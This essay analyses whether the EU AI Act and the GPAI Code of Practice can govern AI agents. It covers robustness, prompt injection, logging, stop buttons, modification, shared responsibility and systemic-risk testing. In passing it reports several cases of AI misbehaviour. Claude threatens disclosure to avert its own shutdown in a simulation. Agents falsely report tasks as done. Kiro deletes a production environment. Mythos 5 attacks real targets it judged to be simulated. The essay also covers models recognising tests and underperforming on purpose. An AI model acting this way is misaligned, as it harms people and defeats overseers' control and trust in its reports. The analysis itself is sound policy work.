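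The losses are out of date, because by December 2026 the models in those trials are several generations old and agents can carry out much longer and harder tasks. Serious failures have continued, though. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes an agent that wrote and published an attack on a volunteer in February 2026 after the volunteer rejected its software contribution. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. These incidents do not show how often agents fail per task, and far more agents are now in use, so agents could still have become much more reliable. But the remaining failures are hard to predict, which is a problem for a provider that has to declare a level of performance.

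Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the robustness requirement suits agents better than the accuracy requirement, because robustness concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions and can be assessed without a set of correct answers. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues object, however, that the text then points to backups and fail-safe plans. A backup does not stop an agent from pursuing the right goal by unacceptable means. In a 2025 simulation, for instance, Claude found personal information in a company's emails and threatened to disclose it unless the company cancelled Claude's shutdown.

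Article 15 mentions redundancy only as a way providers "may" achieve robustness. The general duty is broad enough to cover a cap on discounts, a spending limit or a second check on every payment, any of which would have helped in the vending-machine trials. But the article does not specify which measures are enough.

### Attacks, privacy and equity

The cybersecurity part of Article 15 covers attempts by outsiders to take control of a system. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that its list of attacks, which includes data poisoning and adversarial examples, reflects older threats rather than prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In one incident, instructions hidden on a website caused Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code.

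The legal gap seems smaller than they suggest. Article 15(5) covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use or outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and it specifically mentions inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A hidden instruction fits that description well enough. The technical gap is larger. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that existing defences against prompt injection cannot combine high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency. Article 15 also does little about people who deliberately set up their own agents to attack others. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act deals with such people mainly through the duties of providers of the most capable models.

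Gardhouse and colleagues' points about privacy and equity reach beyond the four articles. An agent that books a medical appointment should pass on the patient's medical history but not their finances. The Act's data rules do little to ensure this, because they mostly concern data sets that exist before sale. As Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge, this is mainly a matter for data protection law. On equity, they note that the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is done once or periodically, while an agent's behaviour may keep changing. Most private employers do not have to do one, so a company could use the office agent to rank job applicants without an assessment. They also criticise the Act for promoting fair access to the benefits of AI mainly through non-binding provisions. It is hard to fault a product-safety law for this, since such laws are not expected to decide who has access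 to a product.

### Logs and human oversight

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can later trace what happened. This assumes that the recorded events explain the result. An agent's actions are easy to record, because every search, email and file change passes through a software interface that can log it. Its reasons are harder to record, because a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. In tests that Nannini and colleagues describe, agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they were not.

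A useful log therefore has to record the tools available at the time, the contents of the agent's memory and the rules in force. It should also separate the user's instructions from the agent's own choices. With such a log, an investigator could establish which applicants the office agent had looked up online and which it had skipped, even if the agent's explanation of its ranking was worthless. Logging is probably the easiest of these requirements for agents to meet.

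Article 14 is harder to meet because it requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override or reverse the output, and halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. These duties presuppose that someone can follow the system's behaviour in time to act, and that stopping it ends the danger.

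Gardhouse and Oueslati read the stop-button clause as assuming that stopping an agent is straightforward, which it may not be. An agent can act faster than anyone can watch, and once it has placed an order or made a payment, there may be no safe state to return to. Gardhouse and colleagues add that someone must specify in advance which events should trigger a kill switch, which is often impossible when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation.

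They are right that agents can do things that nobody can undo, but the clause probably requires less than they assume. On a narrower reading, a halt in a safe state means that stopping must not itself leave people in danger, not that the machine must reverse everything it did earlier. A lift halts safely, for example, when its brakes hold the car between floors. If the office agent sends rejection letters to 130 applicants in eight seconds, a stop button won't help. But the provider could have designed the agent to hold the letters in an outbox until a person releases them, and stopping it before then would be safe.

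Nannini and colleagues interpret Article 14 as not requiring a person to approve every step, because its measures apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Reviewing a harmless web search afterwards may be enough. Where an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk, in their view, someone must be able to intervene before it happens, while the agent continues work that does not depend on that action. Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose a similar "traffic light" system for contracts, which authorises tasks in stages according to their operational risk.

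The outbox also has a weakness, because the manager may click "send all" without reading the letters. Reed and colleagues warn of a clear risk that people will at some point rubber-stamp what an AI system suggests. Careful approval also takes time, and saving time is the main reason to buy an agent. The Act puts most of the burden on the provider, who must design the oversight measures, while Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to put complex measures into practice. Deployers must at least follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to a competent person, so a plain instruction such as "read each rejection before release" probably binds them, though that person may still not read every letter carefully.

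### What permissions can and cannot do

Pouget and Zuhdi describe the Act's requirements as "deliberately open-ended". The provider judges how much risk there is and what would adequately address it. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, likewise explains the requirements in terms of precaution, proportionality and the state of the art. If that is right, some of the criticism does not apply, because the Act does not prescribe a risk grid or a test set with correct answers, and a provider may justify its agent by other means.

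Nannini and colleagues argue that security controls have to be in the software around the model. Telling a model "do not delete files" does not count as one, because the model may not follow the instruction. An agent that summarises email, for example, should get an interface that can read messages but cannot send or delete them. It should receive credentials only for the action it is about to take, and should never have more rights than the user it works for.

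They also report the "rule of 2", a test from Spain's data protection authority. Without human oversight, an agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and act autonomously in ways that affect people. The office agent arguably does the first two when it opens the applications, because strangers wrote them and they are full of personal details. So it should not send the rejections on its own.

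Permission limits like these work well against harmful actions. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and triggered a 13-hour outage. Kiro could not have done this without permission to delete the environment. But such limits do much less to prevent poor judgement. An agent that ranks job applicants can place women below men using only the access it needs to read CVs and write a list. A survey that Nannini and colleagues cite found that current defences do not prevent agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately hold.

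Every permission a provider removes also makes the agent less general. Once it can read only one folder, write to one spreadsheet and send one kind of email, it is like the warehouse agent, and the provider can count its violations. The Act's defenders and Faroldi agree up to this point, since both would make an agent assessable by limiting what it can do. They disagree about agents that keep broad permissions. Open-ended wording allows the provider of such an agent to argue that it has done enough, but does not give it a way to measure whether it has.

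Nannini and colleagues mostly explain how providers can comply, but they conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the requirements. A supporter of product-safety law could accept that result, since the law is meant to keep unproven products off the market. But when providers assess their own agents, one that should fail may go on sale because its provider honestly believes it passed.

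## Modification and responsibility: who answers for a changing system built by several firms

A conformity assessment describes a product on the day of the check. That is usually enough for a lift, which changes little unless someone rebuilds it. But six months after its assessment, an office agent that ranks job applicants may run on a different model, use new tools and hold notes on hundreds of earlier candidates, and several companies may have contributed to those changes. The AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" determines when the assessment must be repeated, and Article 25 determines who must repeat it.

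### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke compiled, a change to a system after sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The definition sets no minimum size for the effect on compliance. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if it stays with its current user.

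Article 43(4) adds an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system "and its performance" are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This exception is stricter than the definition of substantial modification, which already leaves out planned changes, because the provider must also determine beforehand how well the changed system will perform.

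Replacing the agent's underlying model is the clearest case for a new assessment. The provider's test results and declared accuracy describe the old model, so a swap will nearly always affect compliance. A provider could write into its first assessment that it will adopt any new version that passes a fixed set of tests. That would be sensible engineering, and the word "foreseen" may cover it, but nobody can foresee much about how a model that does not exist yet will behave. If the provider rents its model over the internet, the supplier may update the model while the agent's own code stays the same, so the provider needs a contract that fixes the version or at least guarantees notice.

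For a new tool, the answer depends on what the tool lets the agent do. A second calendar service with the same read-only access changes little. A tool that sends rejection letters is different, because the provider's earlier work on risk and human oversight did not cover an agent that contacts applicants. If the provider described the tool and its permissions in the first assessment, adding it later is a planned change. But no provider can describe in advance every tool an agent might find during a task. Nannini and colleagues call finding tools this way "dynamic tool discovery" and report that the draft harmonised standards do not cover it.

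The exception for learning systems seems most useful for accumulated memory. Suppose the agent notes which applicants the manager chose to interview and consults those notes in the next round. Its model and code are unchanged, but it may begin to favour graduates of the same three universities. Nannini and colleagues treat such memory as a form of the "adaptiveness" in the Act's definition of an AI system, which supports applying the exception to it. The provider would have to decide beforehand what the agent may store, for how long, and how far stored notes may alter a ranking. A provider that lets the agent remember everything indefinitely has set no such limits, so the agent would need a new assessment if its memory affected its compliance.

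### Drift without an update

An agent's behaviour can also drift without an update. Websites change, customers give the agent new kinds of work, and other agents respond to it in new ways. The definition of substantial modification fits such drift badly because it requires "a change to an AI system", and here only the surroundings may have changed. Drift from outside causes alone therefore probably does not trigger a new assessment. The provider must still monitor the agent, keep its performance consistent and correct it if it no longer conforms to the Act.

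Some drift is easy to detect. The warehouse agent in the earlier example passed its assessment with a risk total of 0.06 against a limit of 0.10. A year later, the provider could run the same 10,000 test applications through a copy of the agent and its memory. If violations of the rule about names had risen from 20 to 80, the total would be 0.12 and the agent would fail. (These numbers are invented too.) The provider could then erase the copy's memory and repeat the test to see whether the memory caused the increase.

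A general agent has no fixed set of tasks to repeat. The definition of substantial modification also supports Nannini and colleagues' claim that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently comply. If a provider cannot trace how its agent has changed, it cannot tell whether the change affected compliance, so it cannot know whether its assessment still holds.

How many agents this rules out depends on how much tracing the law requires. With good logs and repeated tests, a provider can often show that an agent's behaviour has changed without being able to explain what happened inside the model. Many agents could comply if showing the change is enough, but few could if the provider must also identify the cause. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to extend quality management to behaviour after release, which conventional quality systems rarely cover.

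The work of detecting problems is also split between companies. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them on the basis of the provider's instructions, report risks and suspend use where necessary. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, doubt that people can monitor an agent in real time when it makes fast decisions on many tasks at once, and suggest partly automated monitoring. An employer with 140 applicants also sees too few cases to notice a small bias, while the provider has many customers but may not have access to their data.

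A different test applies to agents that are already on sale when the high-risk rules take effect. Recital 39 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that once one unit of a system is lawfully on the market, later units of the same type and model are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change ends the exemption, which could happen within weeks for an agent with frequent new releases. But memory and drift do not obviously change the design, so an agent that its maker does not update could keep changing its behaviour for years without an assessment. The rule also gives makers a reason to put off improvements.

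### How a customer becomes a provider

The office agent involves at least three parties. One company trains the GPAI model and is the model's provider. A second builds the agent and is the provider of the AI system. The employer that uses the agent is the deployer. Tool suppliers and the developer of the software that connects the parts may also be involved. The number of AI systems can be uncertain too. Nannini and colleagues describe a coordinating agent with three specialist agents under it, which could be one AI system or four, depending on whether the specialists are also sold separately.

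These roles can change after sale. Under Article 25(1), a deployer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a GPAI system, so that it becomes high-risk.

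The last of these matters most for general agents. Hacker and Holweg argue that an agent with only a general purpose is not high-risk, and that an employer who uses it in hiring becomes the provider. They point out that the clause would be pointless if every GPAI system were high-risk from the start. The Commission's draft guidelines, which came out a month later, treat a general agent as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The clause would still apply to agents whose providers did exclude those uses. Under the draft, the wording of the agent company's terms can therefore determine which company has to carry out the conformity assessment for shortlisting.

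It is less clear what an employer has to do to change a system's intended purpose. The Act defines the term by the provider's own documents, and a manager does not change those documents by typing a request. On a narrow reading, the employer would have to do something more deliberate, such as configuring the agent for recruitment and telling staff to use it that way. Hacker and Holweg seem to regard use in a high-risk setting as sufficient. Their reading could make a small firm the legal equivalent of a manufacturer because of one prompt, which is a strange result. But under the narrow reading, an applicant whom the agent rejected after a casual request would have no provider of a high-risk system to hold responsible.

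Hacker and Holweg identify a similar conflict with older product law. On their reading, a doctor who uses a general chatbot for diagnosis would become the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. The chatbot would still not be a medical device under medical devices law, because the EU's Court of Justice bases that classification on the manufacturer's intended purpose. They argue that Article 25 of the AI Act should prevail as the more specific rule, since it would otherwise have no meaningful effect for regulated products. The doctor would then have a manufacturer's duties under the AI Act but not under medical devices law.

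### What the first provider must hand over

When a customer becomes the provider, the first provider stops being the provider of that particular system. The new provider then has to document and assess a product that someone else built. The European Parliament and Council rewrote Article 25(2) to specify the help it can expect. Where relevant, the first provider must:

- supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance;
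- tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes;
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). But Article 25 is one of the postponed high-risk rules, so its duties do not apply yet. They also leave trade secrets protected.

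The first provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is easy to defend on its own, since a customer who ignores a plain prohibition has a weak claim to assistance. It works less well alongside the draft guidelines on classification. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, advises providers of agentic platforms to make the consistent exclusions that the draft rewards. A provider that follows this advice can add a sentence prohibiting high-risk adaptation with almost no extra effort.

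The outcome for general agents is awkward. Under the draft, if the agent company excludes no uses, its agent is high-risk from the start and the company stays responsible. If it excludes high-risk uses and an employer ranks applicants with the agent anyway, the employer may become the provider and have no right to the documentation. The duty to hand it over applies mainly in other cases, such as when a company rebrands or modifies a system that was already high-risk, or when a customer adapts a specialised product, such as software for evaluating tenders, for use in hiring and its maker never thought to forbid that.

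The exception is also loosely worded. It begins "This paragraph shall not apply", but the same paragraph also contains the rule that the first provider stops being the provider. On a literal reading, a company that prohibits high-risk adaptation would remain responsible for the adapted version, the opposite of what it wanted. The rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation, so a court would probably limit the exception to those.

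The employer may also need information that the agent company does not have. Hacker and Holweg objected in April 2026 that a new provider can hardly meet the Act's data requirements when the model company did the training, because negotiators had removed GPAI model providers from the duty to help. The amended Article 25(4) partly answers this objection by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, explicitly including suppliers of AI models, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. An agent company can use this requirement when it negotiates with a model company, but an employer that became a provider through its own use of the agent probably has no contract with the model company.

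### The one-third rule

A company that modifies a GPAI model, rather than a system built on one, may become a model provider. The rule of thumb in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines is that the company becomes one if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations (the individual arithmetic steps of training), the threshold is:

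(3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 1 × 10²⁵ operations

A company that retrains the model on its own recruitment records might use 10²² operations, a thousandth of the threshold, so the original developer would remain the model's provider. Few customers could afford enough computing to exceed the threshold.

New tools and instructions do not count towards the threshold. Hacker and Holweg use the textbook description of a model as a function, y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y the output and θ the parameters that training adjusts. A new instruction is part of x. A tool acts on y and returns its results as a new x. Neither changes θ, so neither uses any training computation. A company could connect a model to its payment system and production servers without adding anything to the total counted towards the threshold.

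The rule has a reasonable basis. A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on duties such as documenting the model and summarising its training content, and adding a payment tool does not change that content. Tools are more naturally dealt with when the whole system is assessed, but this defends the rule only if the system has to be assessed. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. It fits neither Annex I nor Annex III, so its builder has no high-risk duties, and the duties for the model stay with the company that trained it.

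### Many hands

Suppose the office agent passes over a well-qualified applicant. The model has a slight bias that its maker disclosed. The agent company tested the agent mostly on CVs in English, a networking site returned an outdated profile, and the manager accepted the list without reading it. Any of the four could have prevented the mistake, and each can reasonably blame the others.

Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem". They argue that disclosure duties do not adequately address such fragmented responsibility, and that agents widen the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know. Disclosure does help, but only with risks that one of the companies already knows about. If the agent company knows about the bias, it can test for it, and Nannini and colleagues note that its duty to manage risk extends beyond what the model company disclosed.

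Some risks arise only when agents interact. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that the Code of Practice for GPAI models acknowledges that interactions between agents can cause harm even when no single output is harmful, but does not explain how to mitigate such harms or whether model providers are responsible for them.

An assessor who tested each agent separately could approve all of them and miss a danger of this kind. The AI Act can deal with this when one company sells the agents as a single system, because that company has to assess them together. The Act leaves a gap when the agents come from different companies and first interact in use.

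### Shared duties or a duty for the coordinator

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) propose relying less on fixed roles. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, they object that the Act presumes a mostly linear chain from model to system to deployer, while real products combine several models and services. They want "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law should not favour one way of organising the supply chain over another without a good reason, such as accountability. They would still make one actor, such as the system provider, primarily responsible before sale, to avoid duplicate work. After sale, everyone in the chain would have to share the information that others need to resolve incidents.

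This would fill a gap because, as Meyers and colleagues note, ordinary GPAI model providers and the companies that build on their models have no duty to tell each other about serious incidents. Agents also change most after sale, which is when the proposal would spread responsibility more widely. But a duty to share information is weaker than a duty to fix the product. Even if the agent company, the model company and the employer all know that the rankings have drifted, someone still has to switch the agent off.

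Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, and large suppliers have an interest in flexible duties. Meyers and colleagues state that the views are their own, and some of those views would not suit such companies. They also criticise the Act for largely overlooking the cloud and model platforms through which many models reach customers.

Hacker and Holweg would move oversight towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates several agents. A coordinating agent splits up a task, assigns the parts, maintains the shared memory, checks results and can pause for human approval. Because it directs the other agents, its mistakes can spread further than theirs. Hacker and Holweg also consider a new category of "GPAI agent", with a counterpart to Article 25 under which whoever assembles a model into a widely usable agent would become that agent's provider.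 The provider would have duties similar to those for GPAI models, covering tool safety and limits on autonomy.

They give several reasons in favour. Dealing with a common risk once is cheaper than leaving it to every customer, and the software around a model can create risks that the model alone does not. An agent can also be dangerous even if its model is too small for the GPAI rules. The objection they consider most serious is that most of the risk originates in the underlying model, which the Act already regulates.

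This objection is less convincing for risks that arise only when agents interact, because tests of the model alone may not reveal them. The coordinator seems a sensible place to look for such risks, since it assigns the work and checks the results. The proposal helps less where there is no coordinator, as when one company's purchasing agent negotiates directly with another company's sales agent.

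### Components and assemblers

Defenders of the existing scheme can reply that product law has long covered products with parts from several firms. A lift contains motors, brakes and control software from different suppliers, and the company that sells the finished lift answers for all of it. The AI Act follows the same principle. The agent company selects the model and the tools, assesses the combination, and can change suppliers if one will not provide the necessary information. This is a good answer for an agent that one company assembles before sale, and the applicant in the example would know which company was responsible.

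Holding the assembler responsible for the whole product works less well when the parts change after assembly. A brake supplier cannot replace the brakes in every installed lift overnight, but a model company can change its hosted model for every agent that uses it. The lift company also knows all the parts before the lift is used, whereas an agent that finds its own tools can add new ones during a task. The agent's provider could prevent both kinds of change by allowing only tools and model versions that it has tested. Its position would then be like the lift company's, but its agent would be less capable than one from a competitor without those restrictions.

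## The separate rules for the most capable models

The company that trained the office agent's model is a supplier to the agent company, but it also has its own duties under Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act. These duties apply whatever other firms build on the model, so the wording about intended purpose, which matters so much for the agent company, has almost no effect on them.

### Which models the rules cover

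Article 53 sets out the basic duties of GPAI model providers, which cover documentation, information for system builders, copyright and training content. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

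These rules treat a model's purpose only as information the company must disclose. *Annex 12*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, lists what a model company must tell the firms that build on its model, including the tasks the model "is intended to perform". The company's duties would be the same whether it answered "anything" or "writing software".

The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Since this is hard to establish for a new model, the Act also presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations,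 according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

A company can work out its total from its hardware. Suppose it trains a model for 30 days (2.592 million seconds) on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

This model just exceeds the threshold. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Citing safety measures will generally not help, because the Commission considers that they make a systemic risk acceptable without removing it.

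Computation is a crude measure of danger, especially for agents, whose abilities depend partly on the software around the model. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the computation threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), such models may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or "scaffolding", the software that lets a model work through a task in steps. But the provider of such a model has none of the heavier duties until the Commission designates it.

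The Commission also treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large training run as a single model. Companies therefore don't have to argue about which update creates a new product, a question that causes much trouble for high-risk systems. But models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a release with a new name may also get the later deadline if it was developed from the same training run as one of those models.

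Once a model has systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, placing on the market or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

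(Whether these duties bind a company before it releases anything is a separate dispute about "placing on the market".)

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how to meet the obligations in Article 55, which the article itself does not. Independent experts drafted the Code with contributions from nearly a thousand stakeholders. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets out a procedure that a company can follow from development until it retires the model.

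The company first writes a framework that explains how it will assess and respond to risks. It also assigns responsibility for them. One way to meet the Code's requirement is to give risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development.

Next it identifies the risks. It has to draw up its own list, covering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and add four risks that the Code specifies:

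- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or contributes to accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

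This avoids the difficulty that general agents cause under Article 9, because the drafters listed some of the hazards themselves.

The company then works out scenarios for each risk and evaluates the model. The tests must include open-ended ones that might reveal unexpected behaviour. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must also take part, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company looked for evaluators early and found none. The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and can give the estimate as a rating such as "moderate" or "critical".

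The company judges whether a risk is acceptable using tiers that it defines in advance, mainly by capability. For example, it might define a cyber tier as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and decide which safeguards a model at that tier needs. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do, and the company must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

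Safeguards include filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse some requests and giving access to vetted users first. The security measures must withstand at least an attack by about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million trying to break in.

The company normally sends the AI Office a full report on the model by the day of release. It then monitors the model's use, gives outside evaluators free access, and updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days, for disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to someone's health or property.

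Much like Article 9, the Code leaves the hardest judgement, how much risk is acceptable, to the company. The company must justify each tier, but the Code sets no numerical limit on, for example, the acceptable risk of a biological attack. The company must at least send its reasons to a public authority, whereas a provider that assesses its own hiring tool can keep its reasoning on file unless an authority asks for it.

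### Tests with tools attached

Much of this procedure would suit a chatbot, but parts of the chapter deal expressly with agents. The chapter's list of possible sources of risk includes the ability to operate autonomously, plan far ahead, use tools and evade oversight, and a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

The most useful provision for agents is Samwald and colleagues' requirement that evaluations match the model's expected use, for instance with equivalent scaffolding and tools. A company that expects customers to give its model a browser and a mailbox can't rely on tests in a chat window without those tools. The tests must also match what capable criminals could get the model to do. The company's report to the AI Office must include random samples from each relevant evaluation, and these samples may be whole sequences of actions.

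Even after release, access to additional tools can be a reason for the original provider to reassess a model, although tools do not count under the one-third rule for firms that modify a model. If the provider adds the tools itself and the change undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the tools.

The Code has much less on how to make agents safe when they interact with one another. One of its eight example safeguards mentions ways of identifying agents, special communication protocols and incident-monitoring tools. It does not specify when a company needs any of them.

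### Who signed, and what signing changes

By September 2026, the European Commission's official page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Uuk (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that Meta declined to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many of the riskiest models the Code covers, since many signatories are smaller firms to which the safety chapter may never apply.

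Article 55 binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, so Meta has the same duties as Google. Signing changes how a company shows that it has met those duties. A signatory can point to the Code, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed as adequate. Other companies must explain what they do instead and persuade the Commission that it is good enough.

Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code gives a provider a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard does for a lift maker. This seems to be a mistake, because *Article 55* attaches the presumption to European harmonised standards, and the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing the Code therefore gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance and probably makes its dealings with the AI Office easier, but it could follow the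 Code and still be in breach. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

### Still a form of product safety?

These rules drop several defining features of product-safety law, including intended purpose, conformity assessment and national supervision. As in product-safety law, however, the provider assesses its own product, estimates the probability and severity of harm, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitors the product after release.

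Faroldi, who served on the working group for the Code, thinks the rules still rest on the old assumptions. The definition of systemic risk refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a provider still has to predict harms from a model with open-ended behaviour, and in Faroldi's reading most of the burden falls before release. The safeguards also suit systems that answer a question and stop. A filter examines single inputs and outputs, but an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. Faroldi also argues that filtering output cannot prevent loss of control, because loss of control occurs when an agent gets round such measures.

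A sequence of actions can be harmful even when most of its steps look harmless on their own. For example, an agent might look up who approves payments at a company, read that person's public posts, draft a friendly message about a shared hobby and, a week later, ask for an urgent transfer. A filter that checks one step at a time would be unlikely to stop any of the first three.

This criticism describes the Code too narrowly, though. The Code's examples of safeguards include filters, but also defences against a model that tries to subvert its other safeguards. Its security rules also require measures such as isolated environments to reduce the risk that a model copies itself to outside systems. The duty to test with realistic tools already partly covers some of Faroldi's recommendations for the next revision, such as testing whether an agent produces harmful sequences of actions. The Code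 has no clear counterpart to the recommended checks on whether an agent's goals drift during use.

The Code applies throughout a model's life, including after release, and a near miss or a new way of using the model can trigger another full assessment. Uuk adds that the Code can change without any amendment to the Act. A company may therefore have to deal later with a harm it failed to foresee. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and helped to shape these provisions, so this argument is partly a defence of Uuk's own work.

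Later monitoring addresses the complaint about timing better than the one about foresight. It helps with harms that start small, such as a new type of fraud, but comes too late for a harm that is very large the first time it happens. The four specified risks are listed because they might cause such harm. For these risks, the Code depends on measuring what a model can do and tends to do, and it depends less on predicting particular events than Faroldi implies. A company can recognise that a model has become good at breaking into networks without knowing which network someone will attack.

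Khutsishvili (2025) objects in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* that the law treats systemic risk as a technical property of the model and neglects the settings where people use it. The Code partly addresses this objection by listing the number of users, the level of human oversight and the vulnerability of the surroundings as sources of risk. But a model company usually knows far more about its model than about the settings where customers use it, so in practice most of the evidence will come from tests of the model.

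### When the model suspects a test

Both the Code and the rules for high-risk systems assume that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. That is doubtful if models can recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025), which Gardhouse and colleagues cite, argues that they often can.

The more often a model suspects it is being tested, the less evaluators see of how it behaves when it doesn't, though a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and the model suspects a test in 900, leaving 100 in which it does not. If the model had a 1 per cent chance of doing something dangerous in each unsuspecting run, the chance of seeing no dangerous act in those 100 runs would be more than one in three (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 1,000 unsuspecting runs, evaluators would almost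 certainly see at least one dangerous act.

If the model suspected it was being tested just as much in real use, the tests might still be a fair guide to its behaviour. But a model that mistakes real use for a test can be dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cyber evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of the evaluation in simulation. In the replication, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

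Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was a simulation. That advice seems right, but it applies only to failures. Companies need passes to justify a release, and a pass is weaker evidence than it appears if the model thought it was in a simulation.

This problem affects some of the specified risks more than others. To find out whether a model can help design a pathogen, evaluators mainly need to draw out its full ability, and they can retrain it or change its instructions to do so. A model might still underperform on purpose, but evaluators have ways to look for that. Loss of control depends more on how the model behaves when nobody is checking, which a test the model can recognise can't show.

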